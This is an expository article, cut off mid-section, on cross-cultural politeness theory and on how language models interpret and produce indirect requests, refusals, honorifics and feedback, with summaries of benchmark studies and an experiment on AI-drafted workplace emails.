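# Teaching language models the politeness and indirectness norms of different cultures

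## What is pragmatic competence, and how does it differ between cultures?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand and produce language that fits the social situation, beyond grammar and literal meaning. Linguists have studied it mostly in people, and most closely in fluent second-language speakers who still give offence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the same difficulty and can write fluent Japanese that is inappropriate for a message to one's boss. Any attempt to teach models to do better has to start from what linguists know about people.

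*The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* (Takahashi and Beebe, 1987) compared how 20 Americans writing in English and 20 Japanese writing in Japanese declined a boss's invitation to a party. The Americans typically opened with something warm, then said they were sorry, then gave a reason. The Japanese typically opened with an apology, though some also began warmly, then gave a reason and often finished by hedging or apologising again. Their reasons also tended to be vaguer. An invented reply in the American pattern might be "That sounds wonderful! I'm so sorry, though, my sister is flying in that evening." One in the Japanese pattern, translated into English, might be "I'm very sorry. There is something I have to see to that evening, so it's a little... I really am sorry."

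The American and Japanese ways of refusing are each polite at home. Takahashi and Beebe note that to an American, a refusal that opens with regret sounds slightly abrupt, and a vague excuse such as "something I have to see to" may sound made up. Trying harder to be polite can make matters worse. Some of the most fluent Japanese learners in the study wrote that they felt "honored" by the offer or the invitation, which is common in Japanese but too formal for a house party in American English. Takahashi and Beebe did not test Americans writing in Japanese, but they would probably have the reverse problem. A Japanese boss who expects an apology first would instead get enthusiasm, then a quick "sorry", then a specific family commitment, and would probably find the refusal too casual.

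The two groups answered eleven other situations as well, with refusals to bosses, equals and juniors. The average number of times each person used a given move, over all twelve, shows where they parted:

| Move | Japanese, in Japanese | Americans, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal ("No", "I can't") | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Excuse or reason | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Avoidance (hedging, hesitating, changing the subject) | 4.3 | 1.5 |
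| Positive opinion ("I'd love to") | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Offer of an alternative | 1.9 | 0.8 |

All the groups give reasons when they refuse, but they differ in what they say before and after those reasons. The table is based on written answers to a questionnaire, and people can refuse differently in speech. In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama had eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women act out the refusal of a request. The Japanese speakers used more sentence fragments, which fits the table. But the Americans frequently proposed other plans, which Japanese respondents had done more often in the questionnaire.

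### Face, and the weight of a request

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context contributes to meaning. One of its founding ideas, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I accept your apology" is performing the acceptance rather than describing it. These actions, called speech acts, include requests, refusals, apologies and thanks, and a speaker can word each of them in many ways. Mitigation is wording that softens a speech act, such as a hedge, an apology or a reason. Indirectness means leaving the hearer to infer what the speaker wants, as when someone says "It's cold in here" to get the window shut.

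The standard explanation for why people go to this trouble is face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and the linguists Brown and Levinson built the field's most influential theory on it in *Politeness* (1987). They divided face into positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act freely and without imposition. A request threatens the hearer's negative face. Turning down the boss's party threatens the boss's positive face, since it implies that the party was not worth rearranging anything for. Brown and Levinson call these face-threatening acts.

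A speaker can perform a face-threatening act in one of four ways, or decide not to perform it. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates all five options with one chore. The right-hand column below is a scale invented for the example that follows.

| Strategy | Example | Weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("bald on record") | Wash the dishes. | 3–5 |
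| Positive politeness: stress solidarity | How about washing the dishes for us? | 6–8 |
| Negative politeness: stress the hearer's freedom to decline | Could you do the dishes? | 9–11 |
| Off-record hint | I wonder if we have any clean dishes. | 12–14 |
| Say nothing | | 15 |

The heavier the threat, the further down the table a sensible speaker goes. Brown and Levinson express the weight of an act x as a sum:

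W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x)

S is the speaker and H is the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as the culture ranks it.

Suppose a junior analyst needs a manager to read a draft tonight, and we score each term from 1 to 5. In culture A, the two are on familiar terms (D = 2), managers have little power over juniors (P = 2), and an evening's reading is a small request (R = 2). The total is 6, so positive politeness is enough: "You're the best editor we've got, fancy a quick look at this tonight?" In culture B, people in the same two jobs are more distant (D = 3), the manager has a good deal of power (P = 4), and asking for someone's evening is a serious imposition (R = 5). The total is 12, so the analyst hints: "The draft goes out tomorrow and I'm still uneasy about the middle part." If culture B treated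 requests for someone's evening as lightly as culture A does (R = 2), the total would drop to 9 and the analyst could ask directly, with an apology: "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly look at this tonight?"

If either analyst spoke the same way in the other's office, the problem with the party invitation would arise again. The manager in culture A would take the hint literally, say "I'm sure it'll be fine" and go home. The manager in culture B would think the junior analyst was being too familiar.

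The formula loses information about where the weight came from because it only keeps the sum. A small favour from a stranger and a large one from a close friend can add up to the same total, but few people would word the two requests alike. The order of the strategies is also a problem. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka found that Israeli informants rated hints relatively low for politeness. Hebrew speakers associate straight talk, which they call *dugri*, with sincerity and solidarity. Blum-Kulka points out that the theory can account for this because cultural norms enter through R. However, a different R can only explain why a speaker chooses a different strategy, not why raters would rank the strategies themselves in a different order.

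### Wrong words and wrong judgements

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished two ways a competent speaker of a language can go wrong in it. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker gets the right total from the formula but chooses an expression that has a different force for native speakers than the speaker meant. In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker assigns the wrong values to D, P or R because they misjudge some part of the situation by the other culture's standards, such as how large a favour is or how much respect a job title commands.

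Takahashi and Beebe tell a story that shows a wrong form at work. President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, to restrain textile exports to the United States, and Satō answered *zensho shimasu*. The interpreter translated this literally, as "I'll take care of it." From a Japanese politician the phrase is a polite no. Japan did nothing, and Nixon was furious. (They date the exchange to 1974, by which time Satō had been out of office for two years, so the details deserve some caution.)

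Another of their findings illustrates a wrong judgement. Compared with Americans, Japanese speakers apologised more often to people above them and less often to people below them, in both English and Japanese. So a Japanese manager may turn down a junior colleague in perfect English without saying "sorry", having judged, as one would in Tokyo, that the difference in rank makes an apology unnecessary. A phrasebook would correct the interpreter's mistake, but it wouldn't help the manager, who already knows the right words.

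Fluency does not protect against either failure, and it may add to the risk. Takahashi and Beebe also tested 40 Japanese learners of English. Beginners living in New York used blunt formulas such as "I can't" about six times in twelve refusals, compared with 3.7 times for more advanced learners in the same city. The advanced group had the vocabulary to be polite in the Japanese manner, and they used it. Takahashi and Beebe wrote that fluency gave them "the rope to hang themselves with", but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. In New York, the order of the moves followed the Japanese pattern in two of the twelve situations for the advanced group and in one for the beginners. Among learners in Japan, it did so in four for the advanced group and five for the beginners. Most of the argument rests on the researchers' reading of tone. Still, several of the advanced group's refusals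 are grammatical and fluent but unlike anything an American would have written.

Pohl (2004) quotes an older observation that ignoring a language's rules of use makes a speaker seem more incompetent, and more foreign, than any grammar mistake does. Listeners recognize a grammar mistake and allow for it, but they blame a missing apology on the speaker rather than on the speaker's grasp of the language.

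### High and low context, and honorifics

*Zensho shimasu* works when both people know what politicians mean by it. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall generalised this kind of case in the 1970s. In high-context communication, speakers leave much of the message to the setting, their relationship and shared history, while in low-context communication they put nearly all of it into words. Japan became the stock example of a high-context culture, and the United States and Germany were classed as low-context.

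Hall's distinction is useful for contrasting styles of communication, but using it to label countries is contested, and he placed countries largely from his own observation. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede rated countries on scales such as individualism and "power distance", and his scores are also contested. They came from questionnaires that IBM gave to its own staff around 1970. Critics doubt how far one company's employees can represent a nation, and it is a separate question whether a country is a good stand-in for a culture.

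Politeness norms can depend on the relationship between speakers, which an average over a whole culture hides. In *Refusals*, Henstock found that when refusing, Japanese speakers used negative politeness with people of higher status but were blunt and friendly with equals and juniors. Native speakers of American English used negative politeness with all three groups. Anyone who followed the rule "Japanese are indirect" would therefore speak appropriately to a boss but sound stiff with equals and juniors.

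Some languages build the relationship into the grammar. Honorifics are forms of address, pronouns or verb endings that mark respect or social rank, and Japanese has an elaborate system of them. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example, which the literature has repeated ever since, is the sentence "Today is Saturday":

- *Kyoo wa doyoobi da* (plain)
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi desu* (polite)
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu* (very polite)

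In Japanese, "I'll go" is *iku* in plain speech, *ikimasu* in polite speech, and *mairimasu* if the speaker also wants to be humble about going. All three state the same fact but differ in how the speaker relates to the listener. Verbs can also mark respect for the person they are about. A writer of Japanese has usually decided how to rank the reader by the end of the first sentence, while a writer of English can put this off for pages.

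### Does the theory hold for Japanese?

That Saturday sentence is also the best-known counterexample to Brown and Levinson's theory, which holds that politeness repairs threats to face. Telling someone what day it is threatens nobody's face, yet a Japanese speaker still has to choose a level of politeness. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, concluded that Brown and Levinson had treated a Western concern as universal. In Matsumoto's view, a Japanese speaker cares less about protecting a private territory than about acknowledging everyone's position in the group, which is what honorifics do.

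Sachiko Ide, working along the same lines, named two kinds of politeness. Brown and Levinson had described volition, in which a speaker picks a strategy to suit a goal. Japanese politeness depends more on discernment (*wakimae*), in which the speaker recognises the social position of the people involved and uses the conventional form for it. Ide allowed that every language has both, in different proportions. Haugh (2005) lists more than a dozen critics of Brown and Levinson, including some who study Chinese and Korean. Most of the critics regard freedom from imposition as an Anglo-American preoccupation.

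Defenders of the theory first replied that, under its formula, speaking to a superior raises P, which raises W, so the speaker adds honorifics. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, is sympathetic to Brown and Levinson but still finds this reply inadequate, because it doesn't explain why a remark about Saturday should count as a threat at all. That objection seems right, so Matsumoto is correct on this narrow point.

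Pizziconi's own reply is better. Part of it concerns another of Matsumoto's examples, *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a greeting used when people meet that literally means something like "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto had taken it for an imposition that shows deference, a combination the theory rules out. Pizziconi points out that the humble verb pattern in the greeting suits only acts that benefit the other person, or at least do them no harm. A student can use it to offer to write down the class's e-mail addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write an essay. *Doozo* normally goes with invitations and offers, such as "do go ahead and open the window". Together, the verb pattern and *doozo* make the greeting a compliment, because the speaker treats the new acquaintance as someone important enough to grant favours. This is positive politeness, and it fits the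 theory once one drops the assumption that every polite act repairs some damage.

Pizziconi also collects cases of speakers changing level mid-conversation. In one, an interviewer who has been speaking formally to an old acquaintance switches to a plainer level when criticising him, which recalls their private friendship just when the criticism might hurt. In another, a police officer watching a bar remarks in plain form that someone is coming out, then turns to his colleague and says in polite form that this is the girl. Rank alone cannot determine the verb ending, because the ending changes while the two people stay the same. Japanese speakers evidently choose honorifics for their effect, much as English speakers choose "could you possibly".

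In *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, Kiyama and colleagues (2012) gave 110 Japanese students scenarios about a chair ruined by rain at a restaurant, a late arrival at a wedding, and a contest to lead a club. In each, another person either defended or criticised their own part in it, and the student chose whether to agree. That person was older or younger, and familiar or not. The situation affected the answers most, followed by the other person's attitude, while age, familiarity and the student's own gender mattered less. This suggests that social position does not govern everything, but the result bears only indirectly on Ide's claim, which was about wording. The students chose only whether to agree, not how to phrase it, because Kiyama and colleagues had deliberately kept honorifics out of the test.

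Dimitrova-Galaczi sums up the common view that politeness lies on a continuum from strategy to social marking, and languages differ in how much of the marking is compulsory. I can't easily think of evidence that would now push anyone to either extreme. A language model needs to know or guess who is addressing whom to write Japanese at all. Writing it well also requires knowing when a speaker would depart from the expected form and what that would convey.

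### Where a model's style can be set

A language model learns its manner in stages, and developers or users can intervene at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The collection includes refusals, requests and apologies, in whatever languages and proportions they happen to occur, and nobody labels them as polite or rude.

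Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on examples of desired responses. To change how a model declines invitations in Japanese, a developer could collect several thousand refusals written by Japanese office workers, each labeled with who was writing to whom, and train the model on them.

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked the better one. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. Either way, the model picks up the raters' own manners from their choices. If most raters prefer the breezy American refusal, the model will drift towards it, including in languages where it sounds wrong.

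Interface-level controls come last and don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They include an instruction in the prompt ("decline as a Japanese employee would decline a department head"), a tone setting, or a saved profile of the user's culture. They are very easy to change, and one user's choice need not affect anybody else. The output still depends on what the model learned earlier about Japanese employees and department heads, and the model returns to its default in a new conversation without the instruction or setting.

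## What norms do models follow when nobody tells them?

Suppose someone in Delhi invites a colleague to dinner, gets the reply *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try"), and asks a language model what to write back. The model has to recognize that the colleague has probably said no, work out that the norms of Hindi speakers apply even if the user asked in English, and write a reply that lets the colleague decline without embarrassment. A model can do any one of these and fail at the others. Researchers have mostly tested them separately, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

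### Understanding what the other person meant

In the dinner invitation example, models tend to fail at the first step, understanding what the speaker means. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 32B, Command A and Sarvam 105B) on 578 items that native speakers wrote in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Given "Let's see, I'll try", models predicted that the speaker meant to come. When a Tamil host asked a departing guest "What is the rush?" to press them to stay, models took it as a question about an emergency. All five read a Punjabi elder's "You look quite thin", a conventional way of showing concern, as mockery.

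The researchers chose these failures as examples, so they don't show how often models go wrong. They do suggest that training on more text in a language doesn't fully solve the problem. Sarvam had dedicated training on Indian languages, yet Gemma, a much smaller model without it, did best overall. Models without specific training have similar trouble with Persian *taarof*, an etiquette of ritual offers and refusals.

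*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, November 2026), the newest benchmark that measures frequencies, gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin. Two of its tasks are closely related to politeness. In the first, the model picks the meaning of an indirect remark, such as a hint that is really a request. In the second, the model decides whether an indirect answer to a question means yes or no. An invented example is "Are you coming on Saturday?" answered with "My parents are in town." Guessing would score 25% on the first task and 50% on the second.

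| Model | Indirect remarks, English | Indirect remarks, Mandarin | Yes or no, English | Yes or no, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 100% | 86% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 98% | 66% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 90% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 90% | 67% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 83% | 65% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 75% | 70% | 56% |
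| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 37% | 63% | 48% |

The best models score high on indirect remarks, but yes-or-no replies are closer to a soft refusal, and on those DeepSeek-V4-Flash does only moderately better than chance in English. Some of this weakness may arise because Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the yes-or-no scores by about 4.5 points on average. The high scores for remarks also rest on few items. They are all exact multiples of 1/60, which fits 20 items per language, each tested with three wordings of the prompt, so a single item can move a score by five points.

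In both languages, when models misunderstood the indirect remarks, they took them literally more than 84% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also found that models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% across all tasks in English but 56% in Mandarin, while Chinese models improved from 67% to 71%. But three of the four English-origin models are Llamas, and the fourth, Gemini, hardly changed, going from 93.5% to 92.9%. The pattern could mostly reflect Llama 3, whose training data was only about 8% multilingual, and Cao and colleagues treat the link to a model's origin as descriptive.

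A model can also make the opposite mistake and find politeness where there is none. Mock politeness is polite wording that carries an insult. In an example from *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026), a friend remarks to a man who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant that a visit from someone so busy is a great mark of respect to the place. Zhang and colleagues had six models sort 100 Chinese exchanges into polite, impolite and mock polite. With no extra help, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Doubao-Seed-1.6 each got 86 right, Kimi K2 got 82, GPT-5.1 got 81, Qwen Turbo got 78, and Qwen Max got 72.

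The models had little trouble recognizing open rudeness. The researchers broke down Kimi K2's errors by type and found that it tended to mistake mock politeness for genuine politeness, though less often when the prompt defined the categories. Definitions also raised Doubao's score to 91, the highest in the study. GPT-5.1's score fell to 78 with definitions alone and to 70 with only one example of each category, but it scored 84 with both.

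Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models beat American ones at this. That is hard to accept because they tested only one American model, and it outscored both Qwen models. With 100 items, a gap of five points could also easily be chance. Some of the labels are arguable too. In one exchange labeled "mock polite", an interviewer asks an actor whether he would mind looking ugly for a part, and he laughs and says of course not, which many people would take as sincere.

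### Working out whose norms apply

A model that has understood the colleague's reply still has to write for the right culture. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) measured whether models act on what they know about where a user comes from. It tested units of measurement rather than politeness, because each country has standard units and an answer is either right or wrong. For example, a user might mention shopping at Fnac, a French chain, and then ask what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The model should give this user the temperature in Celsius, but use Fahrenheit if an American asks about the same picture.

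The main test used 3,672 such conversations, all in English, covering ten countries. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2. When asked directly where the user came from, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They chose the right units much less often, even though they had been told in the prompt to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When told to work out the background first and then answer, the larger models chose the right units almost as often as they identified where the user came from. Those models had the relevant facts but often did not combine them unless the steps were spelled out.

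Politeness could well be harder than temperature units, because a country has one usual unit but many ways of saying no, and the right one depends on who is refusing whom. A model that fails to switch to Celsius seems unlikely to do better when it has to find a norm and then adjust it for rank and closeness. Miao and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from a different task.

The language of the conversation helps a model adapt to the user's country. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B then identified the country easily and was better at acting on that knowledge, although it still sometimes gave prices in dollars. A user who asks in Japanese for an email to a Japanese boss gives the model a strong clue about which norms to follow. That clue is missing when someone asks in English for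 an English email to the same boss, so the failure to adapt probably matters most where people use English across cultures.

Even a model that recognises the right form may not write it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested up to 14 models on matched tasks in judging and producing language. In one, the model either filled a gap in a German sentence with a small word, such as "the" or "a", or judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. People say "the sun", for example, because "a sun" sounds odd. Qwen3 14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge than as a writer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

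None of the tasks involved politeness, but they are a good reason to read the refusals a model writes rather than infer from a high score on *PILAPS* that the model will write tactful ones.

### Too much padding in praise

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) studies feedback in English. In a typical scenario, Bob has just given a presentation and asks John how it went. The scenario states how much John liked it, from zero to three hearts, and may also state whether John wants to be informative, kind, or both. Zhao and Hawkins built 208 such scenarios from 13 settings, including songwriting and filmmaking.

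In the first version of the test, which was multiple choice, the model picked one of eight replies such as "It was bad" or "It wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with those of people in an earlier study, Llama 3.3 70B's had 0.67, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had 0.41. Like people, the larger models would say that a dreadful performance "wasn't terrible". The choices of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed almost no relation to the human pattern.

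Zhao and Hawkins then had three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) and 156 people write free responses to the same scenarios, and sorted the replies by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. As the number of hearts went up, people dropped the hedges and distancing of negative politeness and became warmer. The models also became warmer, but they kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins give the example "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which leaves the reader unsure whether the analysis has a flaw or the model hedges by default.

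Compared with people, the models leaned slightly in one direction but used much the same mix of strategies. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at 0.023 on a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical and cannot exceed 1.

The 156 raters who compared replies did not seem to mind the model's hedging, and preferred its replies in 66% of trials. The margin was widest where the speaker wanted to be informative, which is where one might expect hedging to annoy people most. This doesn't show that they liked the hedges, because the preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of strategies. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that raters just picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

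There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 66% figure. The human replies came from paid online participants, who had little reason to polish them. The raters were also judging feedback on somebody else's work, and people may be more hurt by "reasonably sound" when it describes their own. But preference data comes from much the same kind of choice, and if raters don't penalise needless hedging, training on their choices won't discourage a model from doing it.

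### Too little padding in refusals

Recent models refuse requests less apologetically and at less length than the findings on feedback would suggest. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models declined about 77% of the time. After checking GPT-5.5's labels against human ones on 100 replies, the researchers used it to label the features of each refusal.

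In 90% of cases, the refusal was stated outright. None were hedged, and only 3% began with an explanation. An ethical reason, which faults the request, appeared in 70% of refusals. Another 23% gave no reason, and few cited a model's own rules or abilities. The refusals were softened mostly by help with something else, with 55% offering another topic or task and 39% providing a safer alternative.

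Takahashi and Beebe found apologies in both American and Japanese refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 also apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

These figures do not establish that models are blunter than people would be in their place, because Li and colleagues did not have people answer the same prompts. A person asked by a stranger for the best place to stab someone would not begin by expressing regret either, and refusing that request is a different kind of act from declining an invitation to a boss's party. The 3% figure for explanations is also uncertain. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both found very few explanations but agreed no better than chance on which replies had one.

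The better evidence of a problem is that the tone changes so little when it should. Replies about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic in the study, but about 40% of the refusals on these topics still told the user that the request was wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude in that situation, and the user may already feel ashamed.

Models can be over-careful in praise and blunt in refusal. Differences between generations explain some of this contrast, because the feedback study used models from 2024 and most of those in the refusal study are newer. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o was in both studies. It was one of the three models that hedged their praise, but when it refused, it did not hedge and gave no reason 92% of the time, though it usually apologized.

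Hedging praise while refusing flatly is backwards by Brown and Levinson's formula, since a refusal threatens face far more than praise does. A plausible explanation is that models learn a cautious manner for each kind of task instead of weighing each act as a person would. When a model gives feedback, developers worry that it will hurt someone or sound too sure, and hedging protects against both. When it refuses something dangerous, they worry that the user will see room to argue, and a flat refusal leaves no such room.

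Zhao and Hawkins similarly suggest that the hedging arises because training rewards avoiding harm over warmth. Li and colleagues leave open whether developers removed the apologies deliberately or by accident. Settling these questions would require varying the training and measuring its effect on both hedging and apologies, which neither study did. The studies also didn't ask a model to write an ordinary social refusal for a user, such as declining an invitation to the boss's party. Safety training may have little influence on such refusals, and the model might default to the style it uses for feedback.

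### Is the default Western?

Many researchers would describe models' default norms as Western. Miao and colleagues cite several studies that found models to be Western-centric, or even centred on the United States. If this is also true of wording, models from any developer, in any language, should request and refuse roughly as Americans or western Europeans do.

The most direct comparison is *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* (2025), which tested GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen on scenarios involving identity, language and facework (protecting one's own and others' face). The two American models were direct and stressed the individual, while the two Chinese models used high-context strategies and stressed the group. GPT-4 also changed its style when the prompt was in Chinese. This suggests that a model's default norms depend on who built it and which language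 the user writes in.

The study interpreted the answers using Hofstede's framework and GLOBE, a later survey of national cultures in the same tradition. Both classify countries as individualist or collectivist, so a researcher who starts from them is likely to find the same division among models. The shift in GPT-4's style is more persuasive because it occurred within one model when only the language changed.

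Research on values gives the Western default more support. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models from every country of origin matched US values better than Chinese values. Both results can be true, because a model could give thoroughly American answers about individual rights in very indirect Chinese. We therefore can't infer from a model's values how it will word a request.

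The English results don't look especially Western either. In Zhao and Hawkins's study, the models hedged their praise more than the American and British participants did. The models' refusals, which gave a moral reason and no apology, also differed from the way Takahashi and Beebe's Americans declined an invitation, though the Americans were turning down far milder requests. When Miao and colleagues gave models no clues about the user, most declined to guess a country, and those that guessed usually said the United States, with Qwen3-VL 32B doing so 94% of the time. The same models gave temperatures and distances in metric units, which Americans don't usually use, but prices in dollars.

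"Western default" therefore describes models' errors in interpretation better than it describes their writing. It fits their misreadings of Hindi and Tamil hospitality and the Llama models' weaker performance in Mandarin. In their wording, models seem to have a house style of their own, in which they hedge about quality, refuse bluntly and readily offer alternatives. This style came from assistant training, much of it in English, and it varies by developer and language.

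The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a good score on a Western politeness rubric does not show that a model behaves appropriately everywhere. A poor score on a Japanese or Hindi test also does not show that the model follows American norms. To test whether it does, researchers would need to have American, Chinese and Japanese models decline an invitation to the boss's party in Japanese, and compare the responses with what native speakers write. If the default is Western, the models should open with enthusiasm and then give a specific excuse, whichever company trained them.

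## What happens to people's own writing when a model's norms differ from theirs?

A model's style would matter less if people rewrote its drafts in their own style before sending them. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss, and they kept most of the wording in the model's drafts.

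Participants wrote three emails to a supervisor they imagined having worked with for several years. They asked for three days' leave at short notice for a friend's wedding, objected to a change in how a project collected its data, and turned down a new client proposal. Everyone wrote their first email without a draft. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was low-context and the other high-context. The Japanese participants worked in Japanese and the Americans in English, and the researchers varied the order of the scenarios and the drafts.

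The low-context draft about the client proposal contains "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time", followed by offers of other help. The high-context draft contains an apology, followed by "I find it difficult to take this on at this time" and a question about whether someone else could do it.

To score an email, the researchers counted markers of indirectness, such as hedges and understatement, and markers of mitigation, such as apologies, thanks and polite request forms. The score is the number of markers per 100 words, so a 150-word email with 12 markers scores 8. They translated the Japanese emails into English first, and one bilingual coder counted the markers with the originals at hand. "High-context" is a loose name for this score, since Hall used the term for leaving things unsaid. In the high-context leave request, for example, the writer states outright what they want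 and apologises five times.

The Japanese participants used more markers than the Americans when writing unaided. The table shows the average change from each person's unaided email and how much of the final email came from the draft.

| | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: change in markers per 100 words | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans: change in markers per 100 words | −0.53 | +4.90 |
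| Japanese: words taken from the draft | 87% | 90% |
| Americans: words taken from the draft | 95% | 94% |

Writers' style changed a great deal when a draft didn't match their culture, but hardly at all when it did. A drop of 3.70 means a 150-word Japanese email lost five or six apologies, hedges or thank-yous.

### How much of the shift is arithmetic?

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a cultural mismatch amplifies a draft's influence. But much of the result follows from how much text people kept. Let B be the score of a person's unaided writing, D the score of the draft, and k the share of the final email that comes from the draft. If the kept text and the added text each have their usual density of markers, then:

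change = k × (D − B)

If people keep the same share of every draft, a draft far from their own style will change their writing more. Suppose that Americans writing alone score 5 and Japanese score 9, that the two drafts score 4.5 and 10, and that everyone keeps 90% of the draft. The Americans' scores would change by −0.45 and +4.5, and the Japanese scores by −4.05 and +0.9, which is close to the actual results. These scores were invented by working backwards from the results, so a close fit is expected. Still, copying alone could produce the pattern, without anyone being more susceptible to a draft that clashes with their norms.

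Another of the study's figures supports this. Each extra marker in a person's unaided email lowered their change score by 0.93, so two compatriots whose unaided emails differed by five markers would end up only about 0.35 apart when given the same draft. Some of this convergence would have appeared without any AI, because the unaided email was about a different situation, and someone who apologises a lot when asking for leave may not do so when objecting to a data plan. A second unaided email from each person would have shown how much of the convergence was due to the change of situation.

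Copying doesn't explain everything, though. Markers take up few words, so a writer could keep 90% of a draft and still cut most of its apologies. Both groups worked from versions of the same drafts, but the Americans' two assisted emails ended up 5.4 markers apart on average and the Japanese writers' 3.9 apart. Unless translation caused the difference, the Japanese writers edited out more of the contrast between the drafts. They also kept slightly less of the mismatched draft than of the matched one. If anything, the mismatch made them resist a little, the opposite of amplification.

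When asked afterwards which draft felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese participants chose the matched one and 19% chose the mismatched one. Many evidently sensed a difference but still kept most of the wording.

### Would ordinary drafts do the same?

The researchers picked their drafts for maximum contrast. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 54 drafts for nine situations, prompting in both languages, and used the situations where the highest and lowest scores were furthest apart. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it overstates what people would meet at work. The average scores for all 54 drafts were closer together:

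| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |
| Average | 7.75 | 10.48 |

A Japanese employee who prompts in Japanese will usually get a more softly worded draft than one who prompts in English, so the mismatch is probably smaller in everyday use than in experiments. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.5 scored lower in Japanese than Claude did in English.

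All three high-context drafts came from Japanese prompts, so the Americans were editing translated Japanese. Two of the drafts greeted the boss with "Thank you for your hard work", a stock phrase in Japanese offices but odd for an American to write to a superior. The Americans kept 94% of such text, which suggests that some weren't trying very hard, and nobody had to send the email.

The analysis also excluded anyone who did not generate both drafts, which removed 3 of 89 Japanese participants but 50 of 139 Americans. Some of those Americans explained that they preferred to write what they felt or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If all 50 had kept to their own style, the average American shift under the high-context draft would fall from 4.90 to about 3.1.

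Another weakness is that the unaided email always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. Neither could raise scores with one draft and lower them with the other, so the direction of the effect is solid, though its size is uncertain.

### Autocomplete and the leave request

Short suggestions from a model can have a similar influence. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of the participants as they typed.

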